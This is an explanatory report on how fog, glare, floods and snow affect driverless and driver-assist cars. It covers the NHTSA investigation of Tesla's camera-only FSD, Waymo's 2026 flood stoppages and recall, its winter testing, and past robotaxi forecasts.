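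In another test, on real recordings from trucks, a lidar-only detector scored 17.7 in clear or overcast weather and 25.8 in fog. The fog score was higher because all the foggy scenes were on highways, where fewer vehicles block the view. Adding radar lowered the fog score to 24.5. It rose to 33.8 only when the network also used radar's speed measurements to pick out moving objects and to combine data from several moments. Even in fog, the benefit of radar depends on how the software uses it.

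Severe weather is also rare in the test data. K-Radar has about 35,000 frames but only 58 recordings, and the weather hides the whole camera image in only nine of them. Researchers have to divide these between training and testing. Successive frames of one drive show nearly the same cars, so a score in heavy snow may depend on a handful of drives. The usual tables have no error ranges, and an improvement of 2 or 3 points in one kind of weather could come from a single easy street.

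The main K-Radar scores also count only ordinary cars within 72 m ahead and 6.4 m to either side, so they don't measure how well a detector finds pedestrians, cyclists or lorries. Some of the detectors are too slow to use in a moving car. The one with reliability weighting processes about four frames a second on a single high-end graphics card from 2020, so a car at 55 km/h would travel 3.6 m between frames.

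Averaging accuracy over frames hides the most dangerous failures, in which a detector keeps missing the same pedestrian. Suppose two detectors each find pedestrians 80% of the time, at ten frames a second. If the first misses them at random, the chance of it missing the same pedestrian for half a second is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, and the tracking software can easily fill the gaps. If the second finds the same four pedestrians out of five in every frame, a car relying on it would not brake for the fifth. Bad weather tends to cause these repeated misses, because fog or a covered lens hides the same person in frame after frame.

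## Can a car tell when it can no longer see?

On the evidence so far, cars can't reliably tell when they can no longer see. In the Tesla crashes that US investigators reviewed, the software either failed to detect that glare, fog or dust had impaired its cameras, or warned the driver only just before impact. A car with several kinds of sensor has better ways to detect impairment because it can compare their readings, though severe weather can impair all of them at once.

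Degradation detection is a system's ability to detect when its sensing has become unreliable, and it matters as much as sensor range. In the earlier fog example, a car whose lidar reaches 31 m can drive safely at 55 km/h on a wet road. If the same car fails to detect the fog and stays at 110 km/h, it will hit a stationary object at about 100 km/h. If it detects the fog, it can slow down, stop or ask the driver to take over.

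### How a car can notice

The simplest method is to check each sensor separately. Software can count the pixels saturated by glare, or detect a dirty lens by measuring how sharp the edges in an image are. The measure has to suit the fault, though, because a foggy image can still have high overall contrast.

A better check is to compare the contrast of lane paint near the car and far from it. The paint is about equally bright at both distances, so most of the difference in contrast comes from the air in between. By Koschmieder's law, the paint's contrast at 40 m divided by its contrast at 10 m is e^(−30a), where a is the attenuation coefficient. If the camera measures a ratio of 0.17, a is about 0.06 per metre and visibility is about 50 m. The method fails where the paint is worn or under snow. A lidar can count its echoes from the road instead, since fog sharply reduces them.

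A car can also check whether its sensors disagree. If the radar detects a vehicle 60 m ahead and the camera shows an open road, one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down before it works out which. This check fails when the sensors share a weakness, as in dense fog, where a camera and a lidar can both miss the same pedestrian and their agreement wrongly suggests that the road is clear. Radar is the most useful check in fog because fog hardly affects it.

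A camera-only car can compare its cameras with one another, which may reveal a dirty lens or glare on one side. But fog affects all the cameras at once, and the car has no other kind of sensor to detect what they miss.

A neural network can also estimate its own uncertainty. Most detectors give each object a confidence score, and engineers can train several networks separately and treat disagreement among them as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. But a detector gives no score to an object it has not found, so an empty road and a hidden car can produce the same output. Tracking helps only if the software has already detected the car. If a vehicle was 40 m ahead a moment ago and has not turned off, it must still be there, so its disappearance suggests a sensing failure.

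Weather reports and other cars in the fleet can warn a car of fog, although fog is often too patchy for a regional report to capture. Glare from a low sun is easier to predict, since the car can calculate the sun's position relative to itself from the time, its location and its heading. The remaining uncertainty comes from clouds, buildings, hills and reflections.

Carmakers could also use lidar and radar on a few test cars to train a network to check camera images, then install that network in camera-only cars. Park and colleagues used agreement with the other sensors to teach a network which parts of an image to trust. The network would learn to recognize an unreliable image, but it could not recover the missing information.

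### Why false alarms matter

Suppose fog, glare or dust impairs a car's cameras for one minute in every 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of those minutes but raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. Over 100,000 minutes, it would give 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones. That means 91% of its alerts would be wrong, and drivers would soon learn to ignore them.

Engineers can raise the threshold for an alert. If that cuts false alarms to 0.1% of minutes but lowers the detection rate to 70%, the system gives 70 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, and it misses 30 of the 100 impaired minutes instead of five. Only better information can reduce both kinds of error, which is the main argument for a second kind of sensor.

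### The US investigation of Tesla

NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in which a Tesla entered glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) estimated that the inquiry covered 2.4 million cars. At that stage, NHTSA had a broad suspicion that the software's controls might not react properly to poor visibility.

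By March 2026 NHTSA had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. It had also narrowed the suspected defect to FSD's detection of degraded visibility, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). On 18 March it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. A second notice with the same title extended the inquiry to newer cars, bringing the estimated total to 3,203,754 cars, and added six incidents for analysis.

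NHTSA found that in the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's responses also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla introduced its degradation detection when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. It started work on an improved version on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the improved version might have affected three of the nine crashes, though an earlier alert could still have come too late to prevent them. NHTSA has concerns about both versions, and in March it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

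NHTSA thinks there may have been more than nine of these crashes, because Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying them consistently.

Nobody can calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes, because Tesla has not published how many miles FSD has driven in poor visibility. FSD had covered about 8.2 billion miles by February 2026. If one in 100 of those miles was in poor visibility, the rate would be 0.11 crashes per million miles in such conditions, and if one in 1,000 was, it would be 1.1. The evidence therefore shows one way the system fails, but not how often. NHTSA has since requested FSD's mileage by month, but not by weather, so Tesla's answer may not be enough to calculate the rate.

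### The questions of July 2026

On 2 July NHTSA sent Tesla 24 sets of questions. Some concern "direct photon counting", a camera improvement that Tesla said on its April 2025 earnings call eliminates the effect of glare. Judging by the name, the software probably uses the camera's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture. Processing usually compresses those measurements into fewer levels of brightness, which can erase small differences in very bright or dark areas that raw data would preserve. But the technique cannot remove every limit, because a saturated pixel has recorded all the light it can and fog reduces contrast before the light reaches the lens. NHTSA wants to know which cars have direct photon counting and whether it would have helped in each crash.

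NHTSA has also asked for messages, test records and safety assessments related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that the company submitted earlier in the investigation. The agency believes the document is relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

The document is not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document "almost certainly" contains an analysis showing that radar catches situations that cameras miss. The document's title is weak evidence for that. NHTSA's description is stronger evidence because its investigators have the document, but it does not establish that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

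NHTSA also asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Engineers could use these distances to calculate a safe speed for each condition. For example, if FSD could detect a stopped car at 60 m in fog, it could drive safely at up to about 80 km/h on a wet road, assuming it took half a second to start braking. Driving faster would be unsafe even if the system had issued an alert.

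Several of NHTSA's questions to Tesla concern the balance between failing to detect poor visibility and raising false alarms. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA wants the reasons and any tests of how this affected drivers. It also asked how two detection systems, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", were performing, including their counts of correct, false and missed detections. Tesla must also describe the trade-offs it made to reduce false braking in poor visibility.

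Tesla originally had until 12 August to answer NHTSA's 24 requests. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting, the radar document and the details of each crash. The requests on detection distances and the timing of alerts were still due on 12 August.

By early December 2026, there was no public answer from Tesla, no recall and no notice closing the investigation. Tesla may have answered confidentially. Earlier in the year, Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having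 to recall FSD*, so it would finish this one by about September 2027. The agency then closes the case or seeks a recall.

### How much warning a driver needs

NHTSA has not published how many seconds passed between the alerts and the crashes, but a simulator study gives a sense of how long drivers need to take back control. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long 26 people took to do so at 70 mph. With no other task, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, with a median of about 4.5. When they had been reading, the median was about 6 seconds.

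At 70 mph, a car travels 31 m every second. The distances in the table also include the 82 m it needs to stop when braking at 6 metres per second squared on a dry road.

| Takeover time | Distance before the driver acts | Total distance to stop | Warning needed before a stationary object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 seconds | 59 m | 141 m | 4.5 seconds |
| 4.5 seconds | 141 m | 222 m | 7.1 seconds |
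| 6 seconds | 188 m | 269 m | 8.6 seconds |
| 25.7 seconds | 804 m | 886 m | 28.3 seconds |

If the alert comes one second before impact, even the driver who reacts fastest of these will not have touched the brake. If it comes five seconds before, the median driver will hit the object at about 63 mph.

The simulator drivers were not in an emergency, and people usually react faster when they see danger. A driver who is supervising properly should already be watching the road and may brake without any alert. The warning matters most for someone who has stopped paying attention or assumes that the software can still see.

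In fog with 50 m visibility, an object comes into view 1.6 seconds before a car at 70 mph reaches it. An alert triggered by the object would come too late, so the software has to react to the fog itself. Suppose the car can see the edge of a fog bank 200 m ahead and takes two seconds to recognise it and alert the driver. The median driver would take over just as the car entered the fog, still at 70 mph. If the car instead began braking at 3 metres per second squared when it gave the alert, it would enter the fog at about 28 mph, slow enough to stop within the visible distance. Tesla says version 15 of FSD adapts better to bad weather, according to Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*, but it has published no data on how much the car slows down.

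In a supervised Tesla, the driver is also the only independent check on the cameras, and the system that monitors the driver has not worked in all conditions. According to Tesla's manual, as reported by Digital Trends, camera-based monitoring does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Drivers put on sunglasses in strong sun, which is also when glare is most likely to impair the road cameras. Version 15 is meant to reduce this problem.

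In 2025 Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, told Tesla she was concerned about a feature that seemed to promote FSD to drowsy drivers. A driver too tired to steer is also likely to respond slowly to an alert. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but they have not confirmed that it was active. Nothing yet connects the crash to poor visibility.

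### The case for cameras alone

Elon Musk's main argument is that people drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes him defending the decision to drop radar with this argument. Roads, signs and signals are designed for sight, and human drivers show that driving by sight alone is possible, but not that it is safe in dense fog, where people also crash. A careful person who can no longer see will slow down or pull over, so the comparison works only if the software also detects when its cameras cannot see. People can also lower a visor or move their heads to escape glare, which a fixed camera cannot do.

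Musk has also argued that radar made the system worse, telling Electrek that it "actually reduces signal/noise" now that vision is so good. The older radars had low resolution, so an overhead sign could look like a stopped vehicle in the lane. Braking for every such echo would cause frequent unnecessary stops, but the software could miss a real obstacle if it ignored them.

Research partly supports this argument. In dense-fog tests by Bijelic and colleagues, one detector that combined several sensors did worse than a camera alone, but the version that gave less weight to unreliable signals did better. Conflicting sensors are therefore a real problem that good software can solve.

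Tesla's record of unexpected braking helps Musk's case less. Complaints about sudden slowing in its 2021 and 2022 cars rose after the company switched to cameras alone, as *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* reports. They also rose after a 2021 recall for the problem, so publicity may explain part of the increase. Tesla then reduced the problem with software updates. Complaints fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025, with only three in early 2026, and NHTSA closed that investigation. Cars using only cameras could evidently brake with few false alarms, but this doesn't show whether they can notice when their cameras are impaired.

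Tesla has a stronger argument on cost and data. Cameras are cheap, and a large fleet with similar sensors can record many rare situations and receive the same software. A cheaper system in millions of cars could also prevent more crashes in total than a better one in a few thousand. If a radar cost $200, adding one to each of the 3.2 million cars under investigation would cost about $640 million. But many ordinary cars already have radar for adaptive cruise control, so cost is a better argument against lidar than against a single radar.

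Fog has little effect on radar, but dense fog severely shortens a lidar's range. Jalopnik's critical article overstates its case when it argues that low visibility has little effect on either sensor.

Musk conceded to Electrek that vision combined with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but he said no such radar existed when Tesla made its decision. Electrek's editor replied that one did, and such radars are now widely available. They therefore disagree mostly about the quality of the radar, not about whether a second kind of sensor could help in principle.

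A radar could help a car detect that its cameras are degraded, even if it added nothing to accuracy on a clear day. It would only have to detect a vehicle that the cameras had lost, which NHTSA found had happened in the further crashes. But a radar that filters out echoes from stationary objects could still miss a stopped car. Nobody has published a test of whether radar would have changed the outcome of the nine crashes under investigation.

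### When nobody is at the wheel

A driverless car cannot hand over to a driver, so it must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. It has to detect the problem, slow down, choose a place to stop and see well enough to get there. Tesla's driverless taxis rely mainly on cameras for this, but NHTSA's visibility investigation covers only the supervised software in private cars.

A car travelling at 65 mph needs about 210 m and 15 seconds to stop if it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared. If it loses its view, it can use its motion sensors to follow a stored map for a short time. But a heading error of 0.2° would take it about 0.7 m sideways over that distance, which is nearly all the room a 2 m wide car has on each side in a 3.5 m lane. Moving to the hard shoulder is more difficult, because the car also needs to know whether another vehicle is beside it. It therefore has to start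 slowing while it still has a usable view, or have a second sensor that works when the first has failed.

Stopping in a traffic lane can be more dangerous than continuing slowly. Suppose a driver at 70 mph follows the driverless car into fog with 50 m visibility. The driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared on the wet road. If the driverless car has stopped in the lane, the driver hits it at about 69 mph. If it is still moving at 30 mph, the difference in speed at impact is about 21 mph. At 30 mph, the driverless car can also stop within its lidar range in the fog example.

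The danger also grows the longer a stopped car waits for help. If a lane carries 1,000 vehicles an hour and the wait is 30 minutes, 500 drivers have to avoid the car. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing, the probability of a crash is about 5%. If poor visibility raises that chance to one in 1,000, the probability is about 39%.

These risks have also arisen on real roads. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted from its reports why the cars had stopped, so the public cannot tell whether they had detected a problem, made a mistake or stopped for some other reason. Baidu's stalled cars in Wuhan put their passengers in similar danger.

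In poor visibility, it is often safest for the car to slow down, switch on its hazard lights and continue to the next exit or a wide shoulder. Stopping in the lane makes sense only when the car can no longer follow the road or detect what is in front of it. Remote staff can call the police or suggest a route, but they see the road through the car's own sensors, so they cannot identify anything that fog hides from the car.

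## What has happened when driverless fleets met floods, storms and snow?

Floodwater stopped Waymo's cars in San Antonio, Atlanta and San Francisco in 2026, and the company now handles floods mainly by taking its cars off the road. Its correction after the first incident restricted where and when the cars drive, but did not change how they respond to water. Waymo is still testing in snow. Pausing service barely affects its published comparison with human drivers, but it means the cars' safety in storms has not been measured.

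### A creek in San Antonio

On 4 April 2026, workers had to pull an empty Waymo car out of high water at a junction in San Antonio, according to Traffic Technology Today. On 20 April, floodwater swept another empty Waymo car into Salado Creek. Waymo suspended its service in the city, and Texas Public Radio (2026) expected it to resume in the week of 10 May.

Waymo described the second incident in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the form on which a manufacturer declares a defect. The car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be too deep, and "proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo defined the defect as this same behavior on higher-speed roads, where a car may slow down but not stop when it detects a lane that may be impassable.

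The car had detected the water, so the failure was mainly in planning. Slowing down and driving on is right for a shallow puddle, and stopping for every puddle on a 40 mph road would risk rear-end crashes. The car had to estimate whether the water was shallow enough to drive through, and none of its sensors measures depth directly.

On 24 April, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall all 3,791 of the company's vehicles that could drive without a human. The recall covered both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system, so the newer hardware did not prevent this fault.

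On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded high-speed road. The recall report calls these restrictions an interim remedy and says that Waymo was still developing the final one, so Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) overstates the change when it describes it as a software update that addressed the issue.

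On 11 May NHTSA confirmed this in a letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), which required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy. Waymo does not appear to have announced that remedy by early December.

### Atlanta, then six cities

The restrictions failed within a month. On 20 May, during heavy rain in Atlanta, at least one Waymo stalled on North Avenue with water almost up to its headlights. The same day, a Waymo carrying Rachael Knudsen, a reporter for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, drove through flooded roads several times before leaving her stranded, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Unlike the San Antonio cars, this one had a passenger.

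Waymo paused its Atlanta service the next day. Quartz (2026) reported that the company was updating its software for detecting flooded roads and had also paused service in Dallas and Houston because of the forecast. Associated Press' *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* describes a forecast of severe thunderstorms in Texas that Friday and possible flash floods along the Gulf Coast that Saturday.

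Waymo paused robotaxi service over flood risk in five cities, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. AccuWeather listed six: Atlanta, Nashville, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. It also reported that service had already resumed in some of them, so the counts probably differ because the list kept changing. This was San Antonio's second pause within about two weeks of the expected return.

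Waymo told AccuWeather that its cars can drive in heavy rain, but that it may pause them during intense rain or when flash floods are possible. It also promised further safeguards, including tighter limits on driving in areas where flash floods could occur.

Waymo resumed service in Atlanta in late May. Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer, called this premature in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) and argued that regulators should first make companies demonstrate safe driving in bad weather, just as learners must pass a driving test. The analogy is loose, since driving tests don't cover floods, and her firm has an interest in such cases. But NHTSA's recall letter did not require Waymo to demonstrate anything before it reopened a city.

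### San Francisco on 18 November

On Wednesday 18 November, 2.31 inches (59 mm) of rain fell on downtown San Francisco, the most for that date since 1918 and nearly 90% of the city's November average. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that Waymo had monitored the storm for hours, reduced the number of cars on the road and stayed in touch with emergency managers.

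At about 10:20 a.m., a Waymo stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manholes. Two lanes had flooded, and the car blocked one of the few still usable (Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Another car got stuck on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, later said at least five had stalled.

Barmann also describes Edward Frazer, who spent an hour and a half trying to cross the city while his car pulled over at least ten times. Frazer could not reach Waymo's support line and guessed that too many people were calling at once. Infobae reports that another passenger, Amy Gutiérrez, waited half an hour at a flooded junction before remote staff moved the car into the right-hand lane.

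Waymo suspended its whole Bay Area service shortly after 11 a.m., at least 40 minutes after the first of these videos, and resumed it the next morning.

People got stuck in floodwater too. At about 10:35 a.m., the fire department rescued two people from stranded cars a few miles from Oak Street, and in part of the Mission District the water reportedly reached three feet. There is no count of how many human drivers got stuck that day, or of how many Waymos got through, so we can't tell whether Waymos or human drivers handled the flood better.

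### Why the spring recall did not prevent the November stoppages

The recall documents help explain why the cars got stuck in November. Waymo's interim remedy kept its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on higher-speed roads, but did not enable them to judge the water's depth or find a way around it. The defect also concerned higher-speed roads, while the November cars got stuck on city streets. A map-based restriction works only where someone expects flooding, and on Oak Street the water came up through the manholes.

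Waymo had paused service in the Bay Area on 25 December 2025 because of a flash flood warning early that morning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. On 18 November it reduced the number of cars on the road but kept driving until the streets flooded. An earlier pause would have prevented all the stoppages, so Waymo either misjudged the storm or set its threshold for a full pause too high. Waymo has not published that threshold, so we can only infer which it was.

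The cars' behaviour may also have changed. In April a car detected deep water and drove into it. In November the car on Oak Street stopped in front of the water, and Frazer's car kept pulling over. Waymo may have made the software more cautious in between, or its cars may always have stopped for water on slower streets, since the recall covered only fast ones.

A cautious rule would explain the blocked streets. Suppose p is the probability that the water ahead is too deep, D the cost of driving into deep water and S the cost of stopping for shallow water. Driving on has an expected cost of pD, and stopping one of (1 − p)S, so the car should drive on only if

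p / (1 − p) < S / D.

If D is 200 times S, the car should stop unless it estimates a probability above 99.5% that the water is shallow. Without a direct measurement of depth, its estimate will rarely be that high, so it will stop at most of the water it meets.

That is sensible for one car in one flooded street, but when a storm floods dozens of streets, several cars stop at once. Each blocks traffic that has few other routes, and S rises for all of them, so the best threshold depends on what the rest of the fleet is doing. Frazer's failed calls suggest a backlog like the one in the December 2025 power cut, but Waymo has not confirmed one.

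Human drivers also have trouble judging the depth of water from its surface, but they can watch how far it comes up the tyres of a car ahead. Waymo's cars could in principle do this with lidar and cameras, by comparing the visible part of a tyre with its known size. If a tyre is 65 cm tall and only the top 45 cm shows, the water is 20 cm deep. This works only if another vehicle has gone first and waves or spray do not hide the tyre.

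### The pause before the king tides

Five days later, Waymo paused its Bay Area service before the weather arrived, at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November. It cited "severe atmospheric river forecasts, historic King Tides, and public safety advisories", according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). An atmospheric river is a long band of very moist air, and king tides are the highest tides of the year. Lurie had discussed the forecast with the company for several days and had asked residents to avoid unnecessary travel.

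By the time the pause began, forecasters expected less rain and wind than Lurie had first warned of. The tides were still a threat, because they can flood low streets on a dry day. On 24 November, San Francisco recorded its highest November water levels in more than 40 years, according to *‘King tide’ waves batter California coast, soaking San Francisco* (The Straits Times, 2026). The next day, high tides left cars partly under water in nearby Pacifica, and Lurie said San Francisco had come through the worst.

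Waymo said it would gradually resume service as the weather improved over the following days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*. Waymo gave no date in advance, and exactly when service resumed is unclear.

| Start of pause | Where | Trigger | Service resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 | Bay Area | Flash flood warning | Soon afterwards |
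| 20 April 2026 | San Antonio | Car swept into a creek | Expected in the week of 10 May |
| 21 May 2026 | Atlanta | Cars in floodwater | Late May |
| From about 21 May 2026 | Nashville and four Texas cities | Storm forecasts and recent floods | At different times |
| 18 November 2026 | Bay Area | Cars stuck on flooded streets | Next morning |
| 23 November 2026 | Bay Area | Forecast rain and king tides | Gradually, exact date unclear |

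Pausing service when a storm is forecast prevents stranded cars but loses more hours of service, because forecasts cover wide areas and many storms are weaker than expected. It also moves the problem to other vehicles, since passengers who still have to travel will drive or call a human-driven taxi.

### Waymo's winter programme

Waymo has made less progress with snow than with rain. Its filed operational design domain in California excludes driverless operation in widespread snow or ice. The company's plan for winter is to collect driving data in winter weather, train the software to classify road conditions, validate the result, and then expand the service gradually. It has taken test cars to places with heavy snow, including Michigan's Upper Peninsula, upstate New York and the mountains around Lake Tahoe.

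The second step matters because stopping distance depends on the state of the road. At 35 mph, a car that starts braking after half a second needs about 28 m to stop on dry road, 57 m on packed snow and 130 m on ice, assuming it slows at 6, 2.5 and 1 metres per second squared respectively. If the software mistakes ice for packed snow and leaves only 57 m to a stopped car, it will hit that car at about 27 mph. Cars can share what they learn, so one that slips at a junction could warn the next, provided the surface hasn't changed.

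Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, while the fifth had 29 cameras and five lidars. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Ojai, a van-like taxi that carries the new system, is designed to cope better with adverse conditions. No one has published crash rates for the new hardware in winter.

Denver is the first test of Waymo's programme in a city with regular snow. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo launched there in September 2026 and is still testing its cars in snow and other winter conditions. Accounts differ on whether the launch opened the service to the public, and Waymo often starts with trips for its own employees. Either way, the launch does not yet show that Waymo can carry passengers through a snowstorm without a driver.

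Evidence from other countries is also thin. In early 2022 the Finnish company Sensible 4 carried passengers on winter streets in Tampere, but with a safety operator on board, so the trial was not driverless. Chinese companies run driverless taxis in Beijing, where it snows on a few days most winters. It is unclear whether the cars carry passengers while snow is falling, because companies can pause service on those days and do not break down their driverless mileage by weather.

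### How many snowy miles would be enough

Validation, the third step, takes longer for snow than for rain because snowy miles are scarce. Qiu and Nixon (2008) pooled earlier research in *Effects of Adverse Weather on Traffic Crashes* and found about 75% more injury crashes in snow, which would raise Waymo's human benchmark from 3.77 to about 6.6 injury crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive at least roughly 450,000 snowy miles (3 ÷ 6.6 per million) without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its injury crash rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

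A fleet in a snowy city that drives 5 million miles a year, 5% of them in snow, would need nearly two years to cover the 450,000 snow miles. Even if its true injury-crash rate were 82% below the human rate, it would have about a 40% chance of an injury crash in that distance, and would then need more snow miles.

Waymo can collect miles in snow with a safety driver first, but these cannot replace driverless miles. At some point it will have to make its first driverless trips in snow with less evidence than it has for dry streets. It can limit the risk by starting with light snow, slow roads and few cars.

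### How much more often people crash in bad weather

The Federal Highway Administration attributes about 21% of American crashes from 2007 to 2016, an average of 1.2 million a year, to bad weather or to wet, snowy or icy roads. About 70% of these crashes happened on wet roads, and only 18% during snow or sleet. The totals depend on how often it rains as well as on how dangerous rain is, so they are a poor measure of the risk of one trip.

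Qiu and Nixon found that crash rates rose by about 71% in rain and 84% in snow. Injury crashes rose less, by 49% in rain, probably because people drive more slowly. If people crash 71% more often in bad weather and 21% of crashes happen then, about 13% of all driving is in bad weather. That is plausible for the United States, so the two figures are consistent.

These averages understate the risk in the worst hours. *Precipitation and Fatal Motor Vehicle Crashes* (Stevens et al., 2019) matched fatal crashes to weather radar and found that precipitation raised the risk of a fatal crash by about a third overall, while heavy precipitation multiplied it by roughly two and a half. The increase may be even larger in an ice storm or a flash flood, but there are few good measurements of how much people drive in those conditions.

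### What pausing does to the safety comparison

Pausing favours Waymo in the comparison with human drivers, because the benchmark covers all weather. To calculate by how much, suppose the fleet stops for a share f of driving, and human risk during that time is k times the all-weather average. Human drivers' risk in the remaining time is then

(1 − fk) / (1 − f)

times the average. For the worst 2% of driving and a risk three times the average, this is 0.94/0.98 = 0.96. A fair benchmark would be 4% lower than the published one, and Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would become 81%.

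| Human risk in the worst 2%, compared with average | Fall in the fair benchmark | Waymo's 82% reduction becomes | All-weather reduction if Waymo matched human drivers in the worst 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2% | 82% | 78% |
| 3 times | 4% | 81% | 76% |
| 5 times | 8% | 80% | 72% |
| 10 times | 18% | 78% | 62% |

The third column shows that pausing cannot explain Waymo's lead. For pausing to account for all of it, human drivers' injury-crash risk in the worst 2% of hours would have to be about 41 times the average, so more than four-fifths of all injury crashes would happen in those hours.

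Two per cent is also high for San Francisco. If Waymo was back by 26 November, its two November pauses lasted about four days together, or 1% of the year. San Antonio lost three weeks of service, nearly 6% of a year, but the roads were dry for much of that time. Human risk was therefore probably close to average, and the effect on the comparison smaller than the share of time lost. People also drive less during storms, so a pause then removes a smaller share of miles than of time.

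The last column of the table estimates how safe the fleet would be if it ran in all weather. It assumes that Waymo keeps its 82% lower crash rate than human drivers in 98% of driving and only matches them in the worst 2%. If human risk in that 2% is five times the average, it adds 0.02 × 5 = 0.10 to the fleet's relative crash rate. The other 98% adds 0.98 × 0.18 = 0.18, so the overall reduction falls to 72%.

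The result is the same if the fleet pauses and people make the same trips in their own cars, because human drivers then take the risk. Passengers who stay home avoid it, which is one reason Lurie's advice to avoid travel mattered as much as Waymo's pause.

The gap between the two calculations would be wider in a city with long winters. Suppose a fleet there stopped for 10% of driving, when snow or ice made human risk 1.8 times the average. The fair benchmark would be 9% lower, so an 82% reduction would become 80%. But if people did the driving in those hours, the reduction across all journeys would be only 66%.

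## What do these limits mean for when and where driverless cars arrive?

Driverless taxis are already spreading through warm cities, and weather will delay them most in places with snowy winters. Fleets grew throughout 2026, even though Waymo's safety advantage hardly changed and floods, storms and roadworks forced it to suspend parts of its service. Predictions of exact dates are unreliable, because companies have usually reached their promised scale years late or not at all.

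### Past forecasts and what followed

| Forecast | Due | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ford (2016): driverless ride-hailing cars in high volume | 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their joint developer, in 2022 |
| Cruise (2017): robotaxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Paid driverless rides from 2022. California suspended its permits in 2023 after a car dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding it in 2024 |
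| Waymo (2018): up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | Early 2020s | About 4,500 cars of all types and 75,000 trips a day in November 2026 |
| Tesla (2019): over a million robotaxis | 2020 | First paid rides in June 2025, with a monitor in each car |
| Tesla (July 2025): ride-hailing for about half the US population | End of 2025 | Paid rides in Austin and the Bay Area, with an employee in each car |
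| Aurora (2024): driverless trucks in April 2025, tens of them by the end of the year | 2025 | Launched on time, but had five trucks in October |
| Waymo (2026): a million paid rides a week | End of 2026 | Just over half a million in November |

Most of these forecasts were right that the cars would work but wrong about scale. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and Aurora, which makes self-driving systems for lorries, met its launch date. Going from a few cars to thousands took much longer, because it also requires permits, vehicles, depots, remote staff and solutions to rare situations. Most of the forecasts came from companies that were raising money or had a share price to support, and none of those in the table specified what weather the vehicles would run in.

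Aurora's forecast came closest, probably because it was the most specific. The company planned to launch with up to ten trucks, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Q3 2024 earnings summary* (2026). The later expansion to tens of trucks fell behind schedule. In October 2025, Aurora expected to have ten by the end of the year, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3*.

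Tesla's robotaxi service is still far from reaching half the US population. In August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) still described its progress as slow going. By November, Tesla ran cars around the clock without monitors in eight cities, all in Texas and Florida. Its Bay Area service was still supervised, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). The metropolitan areas around those eight cities have about 34 million people, a tenth of the US population, and the service covers only parts of those areas.

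### How big the fleets are
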